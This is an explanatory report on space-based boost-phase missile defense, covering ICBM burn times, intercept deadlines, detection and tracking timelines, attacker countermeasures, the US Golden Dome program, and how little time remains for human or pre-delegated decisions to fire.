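# Boost-Phase Missile Defense from Space: Decision Time and Pre-Delegated Authority to Fire

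## Missile flight, orbiting interceptors and the authority to fire

Boost-phase missile defense is the attempt to destroy a long-range missile during the first minutes of its flight, while its rocket engines are burning. The United States is now paying companies to develop a space-based version, in which interceptors would wait in low orbit. Each interceptor would be a small rocket that homes in on the missile and destroys it by colliding with it. The idea dates from the early 1960s, but nobody has yet fielded such a system. One of the main difficulties is that the interceptor has to leave its satellite about a minute after the missile leaves the ground, so a person or a computer program has little time to examine what is rising before deciding to fire.

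The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) models a North Korean Hwasong-18 launched toward Boston from a site near the Chinese border. The Hwasong-18 is a solid-fuel intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile with a range above 5,500 km. Satellites first detect the launch about 30 seconds after ignition. At about 45 seconds the defense has a firing solution, a prediction of the missile's path good enough to choose an interceptor and aim it. The interceptor must hit within 145 seconds of launch, because after that the warhead may have enough speed to reach Boston. An interceptor fired as soon as there is a firing solution therefore has 100 seconds to reach the missile, or 70 if an officer first takes 30 seconds to study the data and consult a superior.

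Those 30 seconds are decision time, the interval a system allows between having a firing solution and firing. People would use them to work out whether the object is an ICBM, another kind of missile or a spoof, and where it is going. When the American Physical Society estimated how many orbiting interceptors a defense would need, it assumed almost automatic firing, with no decision time.

The society (APS) is the main professional body of American physicists. It published a long study of boost-phase defense in 2003 and returned to the subject in a 2022 report, which it revised in 2025. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed missile defense for Congress in 2012 and recommended that the Pentagon stop funding boost-phase systems.

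### The flight of an ICBM

An ICBM's boost phase, when its main engines burn, takes up the first three to five minutes of flight on current missiles and is shortest for solid-fuel missiles. By comparison, the whole flight from North Korea to Boston covers about 11,000 km and takes about 40 minutes. During boost, the engines give off a bright plume that infrared sensors on satellites can detect from far away. The phase ends at burnout, when the last main stage stops burning, after which the missile coasts.

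A short ascent phase follows, lasting from burnout to the release of the last warhead or decoy. The APS physicists count it as part of midcourse. On a missile with several warheads, a small maneuvering stage called the bus releases them one at a time. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes at more than 7 km/s. The terminal phase begins when they reenter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km, and it lasts less than a minute.

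The current US defense against ICBMs works in midcourse. It consists of 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, with radars and satellites to guide them. The 20 minutes of midcourse may be long enough for a second attempt if the first one misses, and they also give commanders minutes to think.

In the vacuum of space, no air slows the lighter object, so a balloon of aluminized plastic follows the same path as a much heavier warhead. The warhead is only about a meter long and can look much like the balloon to radar and infrared sensors. An attacker doesn't need good copies of the warhead. He can put the warhead itself inside a balloon, give every object a different shape and temperature so that none matches what the defense expects, or break up the spent final stage to surround the warhead with fragments. The defense then has to shoot at everything that might be a warhead, and it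 runs out of interceptors. Firing several at each object doesn't help, because the defense still doesn't know which object is the warhead. The National Academies panel called it a "hard fact" that no practical missile defense can avoid this sorting problem, and the American Physical Society concluded that the problem remains unsolved.

(Israel's Iron Dome, whose name the American program first borrowed, has no such problem. It intercepts short-range rockets inside the atmosphere, where lightweight decoys don't work.)

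Boost-phase interception is appealing because the defense does not have to pick a warhead out of a cloud of balloon decoys. The target is one large object with a flame behind it, and it still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit deals with them together. A single system can also protect a very large area. The attacker still has countermeasures, for example launching several missiles at once or sending up decoy rockets, and a warhead may survive the collision and come down short of its target.

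### Why orbit, and what waits there

A missile's motors burn while it is over or near the country that launched it. Ships, aircraft and ground launchers have to keep a safe distance from that country's defenses, typically 500 km or more from the point of intercept. In the APS model, almost nowhere near North Korea is both safe and close enough to intercept a Hwasong-18. Launch sites deep inside Russia or China are even farther from anywhere an American ship could go. Interceptors in orbit avoid this problem because satellites can pass over any country.

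Interceptors have to orbit low, so each one is over a launch site only briefly. A satellite can hover over one spot only at an altitude of about 36,000 km, much too far away for a rocket that has under two minutes to arrive. A satellite a few hundred kilometers up must travel at nearly 8 km/s to stay in orbit, and it circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the planet turns underneath. Todd Harrison, a defense analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Aviation Week that the missiles would come from a handful of places, while the interceptors would be spread around the globe, with only a few in range at any moment (*Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*, 2026).

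Specialists express this as the absentee ratio, which compares the whole constellation with the part of it that can reach a given launch. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Stein, Lewis and Lair calculate it from the interceptor's speed, the missile's burn time, the number of missiles, the size of the area they are launched from, and the time the defense takes to release an interceptor after launch, which includes decision time. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, cites estimates of about 1,900 interceptors for defense against a single missile and about 7,800 against ten fired together.

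Each satellite in such a constellation has three main parts, two of which, the kill vehicle and the booster, make up the interceptor. The kill vehicle is the part that hits the missile. It carries its own sensor and thrusters because it must find the missile's dim body beside a much brighter plume and then follow a target that is still accelerating and may swerve. The American Physical Society (APS) estimates that it needs enough fuel to change its own velocity by at least 2.5 km/s during the chase. The booster, a rocket behind the kill vehicle, propels it out of its orbit and toward the missile. The 2003 APS study used a two-stage booster that adds 4 km/s as its standard case.

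The third part is the support satellite, which supplies the interceptor with power, communications and temperature control during its years of waiting in orbit. The designers of Brilliant Pebbles, part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, called theirs a "life jacket". Stein and colleagues explain that it also carried a sensor so that each satellite could detect launches without a separate warning system. When ordered to fire, the interceptor leaves the life jacket in orbit, because it doesn't need solar panels for a flight of a minute or two and their mass would slow it down.

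China may have tested a space-based interceptor. Three people familiar with the event said that in late October 2026 a Chinese satellite about the size of an SUV fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. It would be the first publicly known attempt of its kind, and it is unclear whether the projectile hit. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, points out that commercial pictures of the satellite show steerable thrusters but no clear sign of a launcher, though an interceptor built for use in space need not look like an ordinary missile.

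### Who gives the order

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. An officer sees a track on a screen, the software proposes an interceptor, and the interceptor stays in its satellite until the officer presses a key.

With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The officer sees the same track with a countdown beside it, and the system fires the interceptor at zero unless the officer cancels first.

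The two arrangements can look alike when the officer has time to read the screen and make a choice, but they produce different results when the officer is too slow. Under the first, the interceptor doesn't fire and the missile gets through. Under the second, the interceptor fires, even if the software has misjudged a harmless rocket and no one has caught the mistake.

Pre-delegated fire authority is permission to fire under stated conditions, given in advance to a lower commander or to a machine. In a crisis with North Korea, for instance, a president might sign an order that lets the officer on watch fire at any missile rising from that country toward the United States without first calling the White House. That officer is still in the loop. If the order instead lets the software fire whenever the conditions hold, nobody is in the loop. Someone could still be on the loop, supervising the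 software with the power to stop it, but that is useful only if the countdown lasts long enough to read.

For a solid-fuel missile, the firing solution comes about 15 seconds after the first detection, which leaves very little time to reach and brief the president. Stein and colleagues also model a faster system that releases its interceptor only 15 seconds after the missile lifts off. It would need a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated chain of command, and they judge that it would leave "functionally no decision time" and might shoot at peaceful space launches. Some form of pre-delegation seems hard to avoid on either timetable. It is harder to say how much of the authority would pass to an officer and how much to software.

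### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

The question has become practical because of Golden Dome, the US program to defend the homeland against missiles. President Trump began it by executive order on January 27, 2025. The order requires a plan for defense against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The plan must provide for building and fielding "proliferated" (numerous and spread out) space-based interceptors that can hit missiles in their boost phase.

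Gen. Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the program, told a House subcommittee on April 15, 2026 that it would drop orbital boost-phase interceptors unless they proved "affordable and scalable", since it has other options. Aviation Week read this as a change of tone. The budget request also suggests that the interceptors are now optional. The Pentagon asked for $1.39 billion for fiscal 2027 under the heading of space-based interceptors, but the money would go to a data network in orbit, not to interceptors.

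Work on prototypes is still continuing. In April the Space Force named 12 companies that will compete for up to $3.2 billion, from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and SpaceX to small firms such as Turion Space. Some of their designs are meant to intercept missiles in later phases of flight as well as the boost phase. The competition has four milestones with prizes. All 12 companies passed the first by August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). They did so with ground tests of propulsion and of moving data from sensors to interceptors, though the requirements varied by company. For the second milestone, a company must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each company that succeeds earns $126 million, and the first to do so gets another $40 million.

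According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026), those flights should begin in 2027. A final test, in which a system must detect and destroy a missile in flight, should follow in 2029, and purchases could begin in 2030. The dates are not firm. The December 4 Reuters story describes the Space Force as "eyeing an initial 2028 test", which may mean a delay or may refer to a different test. Trevithick, writing the same day, knew of no American prototype that had flown in orbit.

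On that schedule the orbital layer will miss the program's first deadline. Guetlein said on September 17 that the first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing weapons and sensors to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike meant to kill a country's leaders, which is a problem for any rule that lets only those leaders give the order to fire. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) also describes a first phase meant to protect the leadership and deter a limited attack by a rogue state. Newer technology would come in a second stage, by 2035. The program's stated aim is still much wider. In April Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told senators that the aim is to protect the whole homeland from all air and missile threats.

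Golden Dome has so far tested its software more than its weapons. Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the first large-scale trials checked command-and-control software and the links from sensors to weapons. Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said in November that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors". The Pentagon has released few details, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were or whether participants rehearsed a decision to fire within seconds.

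Golden Dome's funding for 2027 is uncertain. In July 2025 Congress gave the program nearly $25 billion, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. It did so through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in ordinary appropriations and $17.1 billion through another reconciliation bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated in September that the $17.1 billion was unlikely to materialize. Senate appropriators offered a substitute in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of their bill, lists $9.4 billion in ordinary funds for Golden Dome work. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that restricts new spending.

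Holmes said this was not a concern for the program because it had already committed all its 2026 money to contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). But in August her director, Guetlein, had appealed for help, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*. Both officials can be right, since the signed contracts keep companies at work for now but don't fund later years.

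The government's own estimates of the total cost also differ. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that does everything the executive order calls for. Guetlein says outside estimators have misunderstood his design, but the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings on it. The Senate bill would require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of becoming law.

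## How long missiles burn and how attackers could shorten the window

The time available to a boost-phase defense depends first on how long the missile burns, which depends mostly on the fuel. A liquid-fuel missile carries fuel and oxidizer in separate tanks, and pumps force them into a combustion chamber, limiting how fast the engine can burn them. Bigger pumps and chambers weigh more, so designers usually settle for moderate thrust and a long burn. A solid-fuel missile has no pumps. Each stage is a casing filled with a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidizer, with a hollow channel down the middle. After ignition, the whole wall of the channel burns at once. Designers can increase thrust by shaping the channel to expose more surface.

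The American MX, a solid-fuel missile of the 1980s, burned for just under three minutes. Carter (1984) gives figures for each stage in the chapter *Booster Characteristics* of *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The first stage burned for about 55 seconds and took the missile to 22 km. The second burned for another 55 seconds and reached 82 km, and the third burned for 60 seconds and reached about 200 km. The Soviet SS-18, which used liquid fuel, burned for five minutes, until it reached an altitude of 300 to 400 km.

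Solid-fuel missiles haven't changed much since. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) says US and Russian ones burn for about three minutes and thinks China's are similar. *Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026), a seminar talk by the physicist who chaired the APS study, gives a slightly shorter and less certain burn time for Russia's Yars.

| Missile | Fuel | Burn time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-18 | Liquid | about 300 s | Carter |
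| North Korean Hwasong-15 | Liquid | 289 s | American Physical Society |
| US, Russian and Chinese solid-fuel ICBMs | Solid | about 180 s | Wright |
| North Korean Hwasong-18 | Solid | about 170 s | American Physical Society |
| Russian Yars | Solid | perhaps 160 s | Lamb |

North Korea shortened the boost phase by two minutes when it moved from the Hwasong-15 to the Hwasong-18. Some companies selling interceptors have been slow to adjust. In March 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton presented Brilliant Swarms, a plan for 1,000 to 2,000 small interceptor satellites. According to Wright, its presenters said the boost and ascent phases together generally last about five minutes, and they assumed seven to eight minutes for a North Korean missile. The time they assumed is more than twice what a Hwasong-18 would allow.

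### The last useful intercept

The defense can't use the whole burn, because a missile hit just before burnout may already be going fast enough to reach the United States. The last few seconds add a lot of range because the final stage has burned most of its fuel by then, so the same thrust is pushing a much lighter object. Wright calculated how far the warhead of a 10,000 km solid-fuel missile would still fly if the thrust stopped early.

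| Thrust stops | Range left | Speed that range requires |
|---|---|---|
| At burnout | 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s |
| 4 s early | about 8,000 km | 6.8 km/s |
| 5 s early | about 7,500 km | 6.7 km/s |
| About 12 s early | about 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s |

The ranges are Wright's. The speeds follow from a textbook formula for the path that needs the least energy, ignoring the Earth's rotation and the missile's altitude at burnout:

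sin(R / 2r) = q / (2 − q), where q = (v / 7.9)²

Here R is the range, r is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and v is the speed at burnout in km/s. The speed of a circular orbit at the Earth's surface is 7.9 km/s. On these figures, the missile accelerates at about 0.1 km/s per second at the end of its burn, roughly ten times the acceleration of gravity, and each second adds about 500 km of range.

A missile whose engine is stopped four seconds early can still fly 8,000 km, far enough to reach Seattle and the northwestern United States from North Korea, but not Boston. Alaska is only about 5,500 km from North Korea, so protecting it requires stopping the engine about 12 seconds early. Wright uses five seconds in his calculations of what an interceptor must do, which makes the defense's task easier but leaves Alaska exposed.

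Many ICBMs can fly farther than their targets require, which moves the deadline for intercepting them even earlier. The Hwasong-18 has a maximum range of around 13,000 km. In Lamb's figures, it has to burn for 158 of its 170 seconds to hit Seattle, but only 137 to hit Fairbanks. A Yars needs about 150 seconds for Seattle and 145 for Fairbanks. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) found similar margins for hypothetical missiles. To protect mainland Alaska and the western third of the country from North Korea, a defense would have to hit a liquid-fuel missile 20 seconds before burnout and a solid-fuel one 30 seconds before.

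For interceptors in orbit, the American Physical Society gives these deadlines, counted from launch:

| Area defended | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 48 states, except the northern coasts and northern Midwest | 285 s | 165 s |
| Northern cities as well | 275 s | 155 s |
| Alaska as well | 260 s | 145 s |

The society based its estimates of constellation size on the most lenient row, so they leave out Seattle, Boston and all of Alaska. The choice of deadline matters most for the solid-fuel missile. A defense that fires at 45 seconds, with no time spent deciding, has 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18 under the most lenient deadline and 100 under the strictest. Defending Alaska therefore cuts the interceptor's flight time by a sixth.

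The society's analysis of interceptors on ships, land and aircraft uses only the earlier times, 260 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and 145 for the Hwasong-18. For the Hwasong-15, this is partly because waiting longer gains little when an interceptor fired from the sea must chase a missile that is accelerating inland, away from any safe place to put a ship. A defense meant to protect only Los Angeles could wait until 285 seconds, but the missile could then hit the Aleutian Islands. For the Hwasong-18, the 145-second deadline for Boston is ten seconds earlier than the figure for northern cities in the space-based case. Estimates of this kind are probably accurate only to about ten seconds.

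The defense usually won't know which city the missile is heading for, so it can't safely choose the later deadline. The launch could also come from a submarine close to the United States rather than from North Korea. A missile launched from there needs much less speed, and Lamb says it could hit a US city after burning for only 100 seconds. If detection, tracking and a decision take 75 seconds, the interceptor has 25 seconds to reach the missile, which he calls a practical impossibility.

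### A booster that burns out in a minute

An attacker could also build a missile that burns faster. Designers of the MX and its contemporaries did not have to plan for a boost-phase defense, and the most efficient design had a long burn. Carter described studies of faster-burning designs done for the Defense Department, citing a 1983 report by the manufacturer Martin Marietta. A booster about the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute, at an altitude of 80 to 90 km, if it carried 25 percent less payload. A version of the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile that the United States was then studying, could burn out at 80 km after 50 seconds.

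Such a missile would leave the interceptor only 5 to 15 seconds to reach it, given a firing solution at about 45 seconds. The American Physical Society assumes an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g, which in 15 seconds could move it about 11 km from where it would otherwise have been. Against a Hwasong-15, the same interceptor can reach about 1,000 km. Satellites might see a faster missile a few seconds earlier because it would climb above the clouds sooner, but the defense needs minutes. The interceptor would also have to descend into the upper atmosphere to hit the missile, which Lamb notes would require a faster and heavier interceptor with different sensors.

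At 90 km there is still too much air to release warheads accurately or to put out lightweight decoys. Carter thought that releasing them would take another 10 to 15 seconds, between 90 and 110 km, during which the vehicle carrying the warheads would still be a target. The attacker could instead put one or two warheads on each of several "microbuses", small carriers with simple guidance, so that the defense would face several targets instead of one.

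In June 1984 the deputy secretary of defense asked the Office of Technology Assessment to withdraw Carter's paper. The office put the criticisms of the paper to three outside reviewers, including the former Pentagon official William Perry, who advised against withdrawal. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a hostile account for the Heritage Foundation, lists critics at Los Alamos and in the Pentagon's missile defense office. He complains that Carter was unsympathetic to the program from the start and that the reviewers were biased too. But he doesn't say what the technical errors were, and gives no reason to doubt the fast-burn figures. The Office of Technology Assessment kept the estimate in the glossary of its formal 1985 study, which says that reductions "to the order of 1 minute are possible".

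Still, there is little public evidence for a one-minute ICBM. Wright wrote in 2026 that Defense Department studies have shown it to be possible, but his source is Carter, and the claim goes back to paper designs of the early 1980s. Wright and Lamb both describe fast-burn boosters only as something an adversary could build in response. The designs seem plausible, but a flight test would be much better evidence, especially of the missile's cost and accuracy.

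### Other ways to spoil the intercept

Attackers have other options, several of which work with missiles they already own. In 2003 the American Physical Society listed only methods that some country had already put into service and that North Korea could probably copy.

The simplest tactic is to fire a salvo, which doesn't shorten any missile's burn but can use up the interceptors in range. The American Physical Society estimates that others take about 200 seconds to move into their place. Missiles fired within that time all draw on the same few interceptors, so the constellation has to grow roughly in proportion to the salvo. According to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003), the society's study that year found that an interceptor would have less than 120 seconds to reach a solid-fuel missile, too little time for a second shot. The National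 Research Council said in 2012 that North Korea and Iran had both been practicing salvo launches. An attacker could also set warheads to explode when struck, hoping that the first explosion would blind the sensors tracking the rest.

An attacker could include decoy rockets with no nuclear warhead in a salvo. Carter thought this attractive only in certain circumstances, because a decoy booster has to give off as much heat as an ICBM. Wright thinks inexpensive decoys would work, because the defense would have to commit its interceptors before it could tell decoys from real missiles. They disagree partly because Carter was writing about lasers and other beam weapons, which give the defense more time to observe a rocket before firing. If the defense fires interceptors at 45 seconds, it has seen only a first stage, so a decoy needs only a first stage. By 75 seconds, a real solid-fuel missile will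 be burning its second stage, so a decoy would need one too. Waiting therefore makes decoys more expensive, but it also uses up 30 seconds that the interceptor needs.

A missile can also change course while its engines burn. In a "dog-leg" it sets off in one direction and then turns, for instance heading first toward the northeastern United States and then toward Alaska. The turn reduces its range somewhat. This possibility is another reason for the defense to plan for 260 seconds rather than 285 against a Hwasong-15, and 145 rather than 165 against a Hwasong-18. Smaller swerves late in the burn can make the kill vehicle use up its fuel before it arrives. They are also a problem for a defense that fires very early, because it has to aim at a point the missile may never reach, and its kill vehicles need extra fuel to correct the error.

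A missile can also release a warhead while its last stage is still burning. The warhead then stops gaining speed, so the missile must already be fast enough to reach the target. A missile with range to spare can release it several seconds before burnout. The last useful intercept time stays about the same, since the defense already had to hit the missile before the warhead had enough speed. But the defense loses the chance to intercept during the ascent phase, and a late interceptor may chase the bright plume of a missile that has already released its warhead.

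*Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (2011), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, states that a missile can't release decoys or small submunitions until the booster has burned out, and that "no 'trick' of the offense can violate this principle". The board gives no argument for this. The claim makes sense for simple balloons, which would fall behind a missile that was still accelerating. It is hard to see why it should hold for decoys with their own small rockets, which both Wright and the American Physical Society list among known countermeasures.

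An attacker can go further and replace the whole last stage with several small ones, each carrying a single warhead. Wright cites reports that Russia's new Yars-M does this, partly to complicate missile defense. On a missile with the MX's timing, the third stage lights about 110 seconds after launch. If several small stages lit at that point instead, one interceptor could stop all the warheads only by hitting the missile before then, about a minute before burnout.

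Finally, the attacker can shoot at the interceptors first. Their orbits are low and predictable, and Wright notes that short-range missiles could destroy a few of them before they came over the launch site, opening a gap for the ICBMs to fly through. Jamming the links between satellites might have some of the same effect. At a November 2025 panel on Golden Dome, speakers suggested making the support satellites maneuverable, but Wright doubts that a large satellite could dodge a small, agile weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment was less definite in 1988, when it wrote that the survival of any such defense would depend on a continuing competition between weapons and countermeasures. Attacking satellites has a serious drawback for the attacker because it gives warning. A commander who had just lost several interceptors would need less than 30 seconds to judge that the next rocket may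 be hostile.

### Whether a redesign is worth it

Supporters of boost-phase defense can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that these countermeasures are harder to make than decoy balloons. Wilkening (2004), in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, counts this among the attractions of boost-phase systems. An aluminized balloon weighs almost nothing and fits on an existing missile, while a fast-burn booster is a new missile that the attacker must design, test and buy in quantity. The 25 percent loss of payload would take two or three warheads off a missile that carries ten, leaving the defense fewer to stop. Carter estimated that the small Midgetman variants would cost $10 million to $15 million each in a run of 1,000, or two to three times as much per warhead as the MX.

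The defense can respond as well. *Reduction in coverage of KEW (kinetic energy weapons) boost-phase-intercept system*, a study finished in July 1986, used a simplified model to weigh shorter burn times and later firing against possible improvements in the interceptors. Faster interceptors or lower orbits recover some of the lost coverage because they cut the time an interceptor takes to arrive. But a faster interceptor needs much more fuel, and a satellite in a lower orbit encounters more drag and uses up its propellant sooner.

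Another reply is that the boost-phase layer doesn't have to stop everything. In 2003 the Missile Defense Agency answered the American Physical Society by describing boost-phase weapons as one part of a layered system. *Near-term boost-phase defense sensitivities* estimates that about a quarter of the warheads on large missiles, whether in scattered silos or on mobile launchers, would get through the boost phase and have to be handled by a midcourse layer. At the expected cost and performance, the combination pays for itself. If the interceptors do worse than expected, or the sensors cost more, the margin disappears. The midcourse layer is the weak point, because a modest number of missiles with good decoys could defeat it even after the boost-phase layer had thinned the attack.

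An attacker could also build more ordinary ICBMs instead of developing an expensive, faster-burning booster. The American Physical Society estimates that each additional ICBM costs about $20 million, based on the price of the American Minuteman III. A country that can overwhelm the interceptors within range by adding a few of these missiles has little reason to spend years on a new booster. That may be why nobody seems to have built one, or the reason may be that there has never been a boost-phase defense to defeat.

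It is hard to judge from the record how quickly attackers would adapt. In 2003 US intelligence expected that North Korea and Iran could both deploy solid-fuel ICBMs within ten years. North Korea was still relying on liquid fuel in 2012, and first flew the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel ICBM, in 2023. The National Research Council nevertheless expected North Korea to switch to solid fuel before the United States could build a space-based defense, which would then "probably be obsolete before it is deployed". North Korea did switch first, but the United States was making little effort to build such a defense. Switching from liquid to ordinary solid fuel is also much easier than shortening the burn to one minute, because several countries had already made that switch.

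The American Physical Society thinks a space-based system would take a decade or more to build and about as long again to improve substantially, so its designers have to guess what missiles they will face in the late 2030s. Short-lived satellites might help a little. Booz Allen expects its satellites to last four or five years, and each replacement set could carry faster interceptors. Faster interceptors would be useful against a missile that burned for 150 seconds instead of 170, but would do very little against one that burned for 50.

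## From launch detection to the order to fire

The last useful intercept time sets the end of an engagement. The defense also loses time at the start, because it can't fire until satellites have seen the missile and followed it long enough to aim. The interceptor can fly for whatever time is left:

flight time = last useful intercept − detection time − tracking time − decision time

The American Physical Society gives the following times for its two model missiles. The deadlines are the most lenient and leave northern cities and Alaska undefended.

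| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 45 s after launch | 30 s after launch |
| Tracking takes another | 20 s | 15 s |
| Firing solution is ready | 65 s after launch | 45 s after launch |
| Last useful intercept | 285 s after launch | 165 s after launch |
| Flight time with no decision time | 220 s | 120 s |
| Flight time with 30 s of decision time | 190 s | 90 s |

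Thirty seconds of decision time uses up about a seventh of the interceptor's flight time against the liquid-fuel missile and a quarter against the solid-fuel one. If the defense must also protect Alaska, the solid-fuel share rises to 30 percent.

### How satellites see a launch

Warning satellites look for infrared light that comes largely from hot water vapor and carbon dioxide in the missile's plume. The plume grows brighter as the missile climbs, partly because unburned exhaust gases catch fire in the surrounding air. It is brightest at an altitude of about 30 km, where the sensors can easily detect it, but a solid-fuel missile takes about a minute to get that high, and defenders want to detect it much sooner.

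Near the ground, the plume is hard to distinguish from fires, sunlight glinting off the sea and bright cloud tops. Designers therefore tune the sensor to wavelengths of 2.7 to 2.9 micrometers, which water vapor in the air absorbs, as explained in *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), the full text of the society's 2003 study. Most of that vapor lies low in the atmosphere, so it hides the ground and most clouds from the satellite, but it also hides a missile that has just left its launcher. Even in clear weather, the older American warning satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), in service since 1970, detect a large rocket only when it reaches about 10 km.

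A sensor tuned to other wavelengths could see down to the ground on a clear day, but it would have to pick out the plume against a bright, cluttered landscape. Thick cloud, which is present about 20 percent of the time at middle latitudes, would still block its view. Dense cloud rarely reaches above 7 km, so Barton and colleagues assume that a modern system would reliably see a large rocket once it passed that altitude. A solid-fuel missile takes about 30 seconds to get that high, while a liquid-fuel missile takes 40 to 50 because it accelerates more slowly.

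On many days, detection would come earlier. The average cloud top over land is at 4.7 km, which a solid-fuel missile would pass after about 25 seconds if it climbed with constant acceleration. But the attacker can wait for bad weather, so a defense has to be designed for a cloudy day.

### What tracking has to establish

At first the satellite detects only a bright spot, which might be a jet's afterburner or sunlight on high cirrus cloud. The number of false alarms depends on how bright a spot must be before the system reports it. In a difficult, cloudy scene, a threshold low enough to catch a small rocket early in its flight gives a false alarm in about one pixel out of 10,000 on every scan. With pixels 1.8 km across, that would be about four false alarms per scan over an area the size of North Korea. Raising the threshold by a third cuts the rate to about one pixel in a million. An ICBM's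 plume is much brighter than a small rocket's, so the defense can use a higher threshold, but a single bright pixel is still weak evidence of a launch.

The system follows the spot through a series of images to check that it moves as fast as a large rocket would and to estimate its direction. Barton and colleagues concluded that the defense can aim an interceptor once it knows the missile's direction to within 7 degrees, as long as it keeps sending corrections after firing. Their modern sensor would need about 15 seconds to reach that accuracy for a solid-fuel missile and 20 for a liquid-fuel one, which moves more slowly at first.

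Predicting the missile's heading to within 7 degrees is a loose requirement. The National Research Council's model of a solid-fuel missile burns out 519 km from its launch point, so a 7-degree error would put the predicted burnout position about 64 km to one side of the actual one. The interceptor has to correct for that error in flight, first by steering its booster and then by using the kill vehicle's own fuel.

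The first firing solution also lacks much of what a commander would want to know. Routes from North Korea to major American cities fan out over about 40 degrees, so a heading that can be off by up to 7 degrees either way doesn't identify the target. The defense may not even know whether the rocket is an ICBM, a shorter-range missile or a space launcher.

The defense may not know whether the missile burns liquid or solid fuel. It has 100 seconds more to reach a liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 than a solid-fuel Hwasong-18, and could use some of that time to decide whether to fire. But until it is sure that the missile is the liquid-fuel type, it has to act as if it had only the shorter time. A wrong guess would also misdirect the interceptor, because the two types would be in very different places when it arrived.

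### Firing almost automatically

The American Physical Society writes that even an interceptor committed at 45 or 65 seconds must be fired "almost automatically". As soon as the software has a direction accurate enough to aim by, it has to choose an interceptor and send the order to fire.

The National Research Council described a process in which a computer program would make most of the decision to intercept, and the operator would do little more than confirm that the system seemed to be working properly. Senior officers and civilian leaders would exercise their authority beforehand by setting the rules written into the program.

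The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, an American program canceled in 2009, shows how the military planned to work at this speed. The interceptor was to be a fast rocket on a mobile ground launcher. When headquarters expected combat, the unit's commander would have needed "Weapons Free" status, a form of pre-delegated authority to fire. Satellites would then have reported a launch directly to the unit, whose command-and-control system would have evaluated and classified the threat and launched an interceptor.

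The published times may be optimistic even for an automatic system. *Boost phase defense against intercontinental ballistic missiles*, a Physics Today article by members of the 2003 study group, says they did not consider battle management, communications, command, control or reliability. So at 45 seconds the sensors have collected enough data for a firing solution, but the software still has to assign targets if several missiles are rising, and the order has to reach the right satellite.

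Some people have proposed firing even sooner. If a sensor could detect a missile the moment it left its silo, the defense could send an interceptor toward the middle of the corridor that missiles from that site would use, then correct its course as better data came in. The National Research Council found in 2012 that committing an interceptor earlier than the council's standard timeline would be counterproductive, even with immediate detection. That timeline, which is close to the American Physical Society's, allows 15 seconds of tracking after a missile climbs past 7.5 km, so that the missile has enough horizontal speed for the defense to tell roughly where it is going.

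The council put its analysis in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check the numbers. Its public reasoning is that a missile climbs steeply at first and only gradually leans toward its target, so an interceptor fired during the steep climb may start so far off course that it runs out of fuel correcting the error. Wright notes that extra fuel would make every interceptor in the constellation heavier. With so few interceptors in range, a defense that fires too soon may also waste one on a missile that was never a serious threat.

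This argument depends on how much fuel the kill vehicle carries and how quickly the tracking improves after firing, and both could change with a new design. A defender with interceptors to spare might also accept wasting some for a few more seconds of flight. But nobody has published a calculation showing that very early firing would be worthwhile.

### What 30 more seconds reveal

If the defense waits until 75 seconds after launch to fire at a solid-fuel missile, it has a longer track and can predict more precisely where the missile will be when the interceptor arrives. According to Wright, the missile gains less than 10 km in altitude and in distance downrange between 30 and 45 seconds. By 75 seconds it has traveled about 70 km, but it has also used roughly 40 percent of its burn time.

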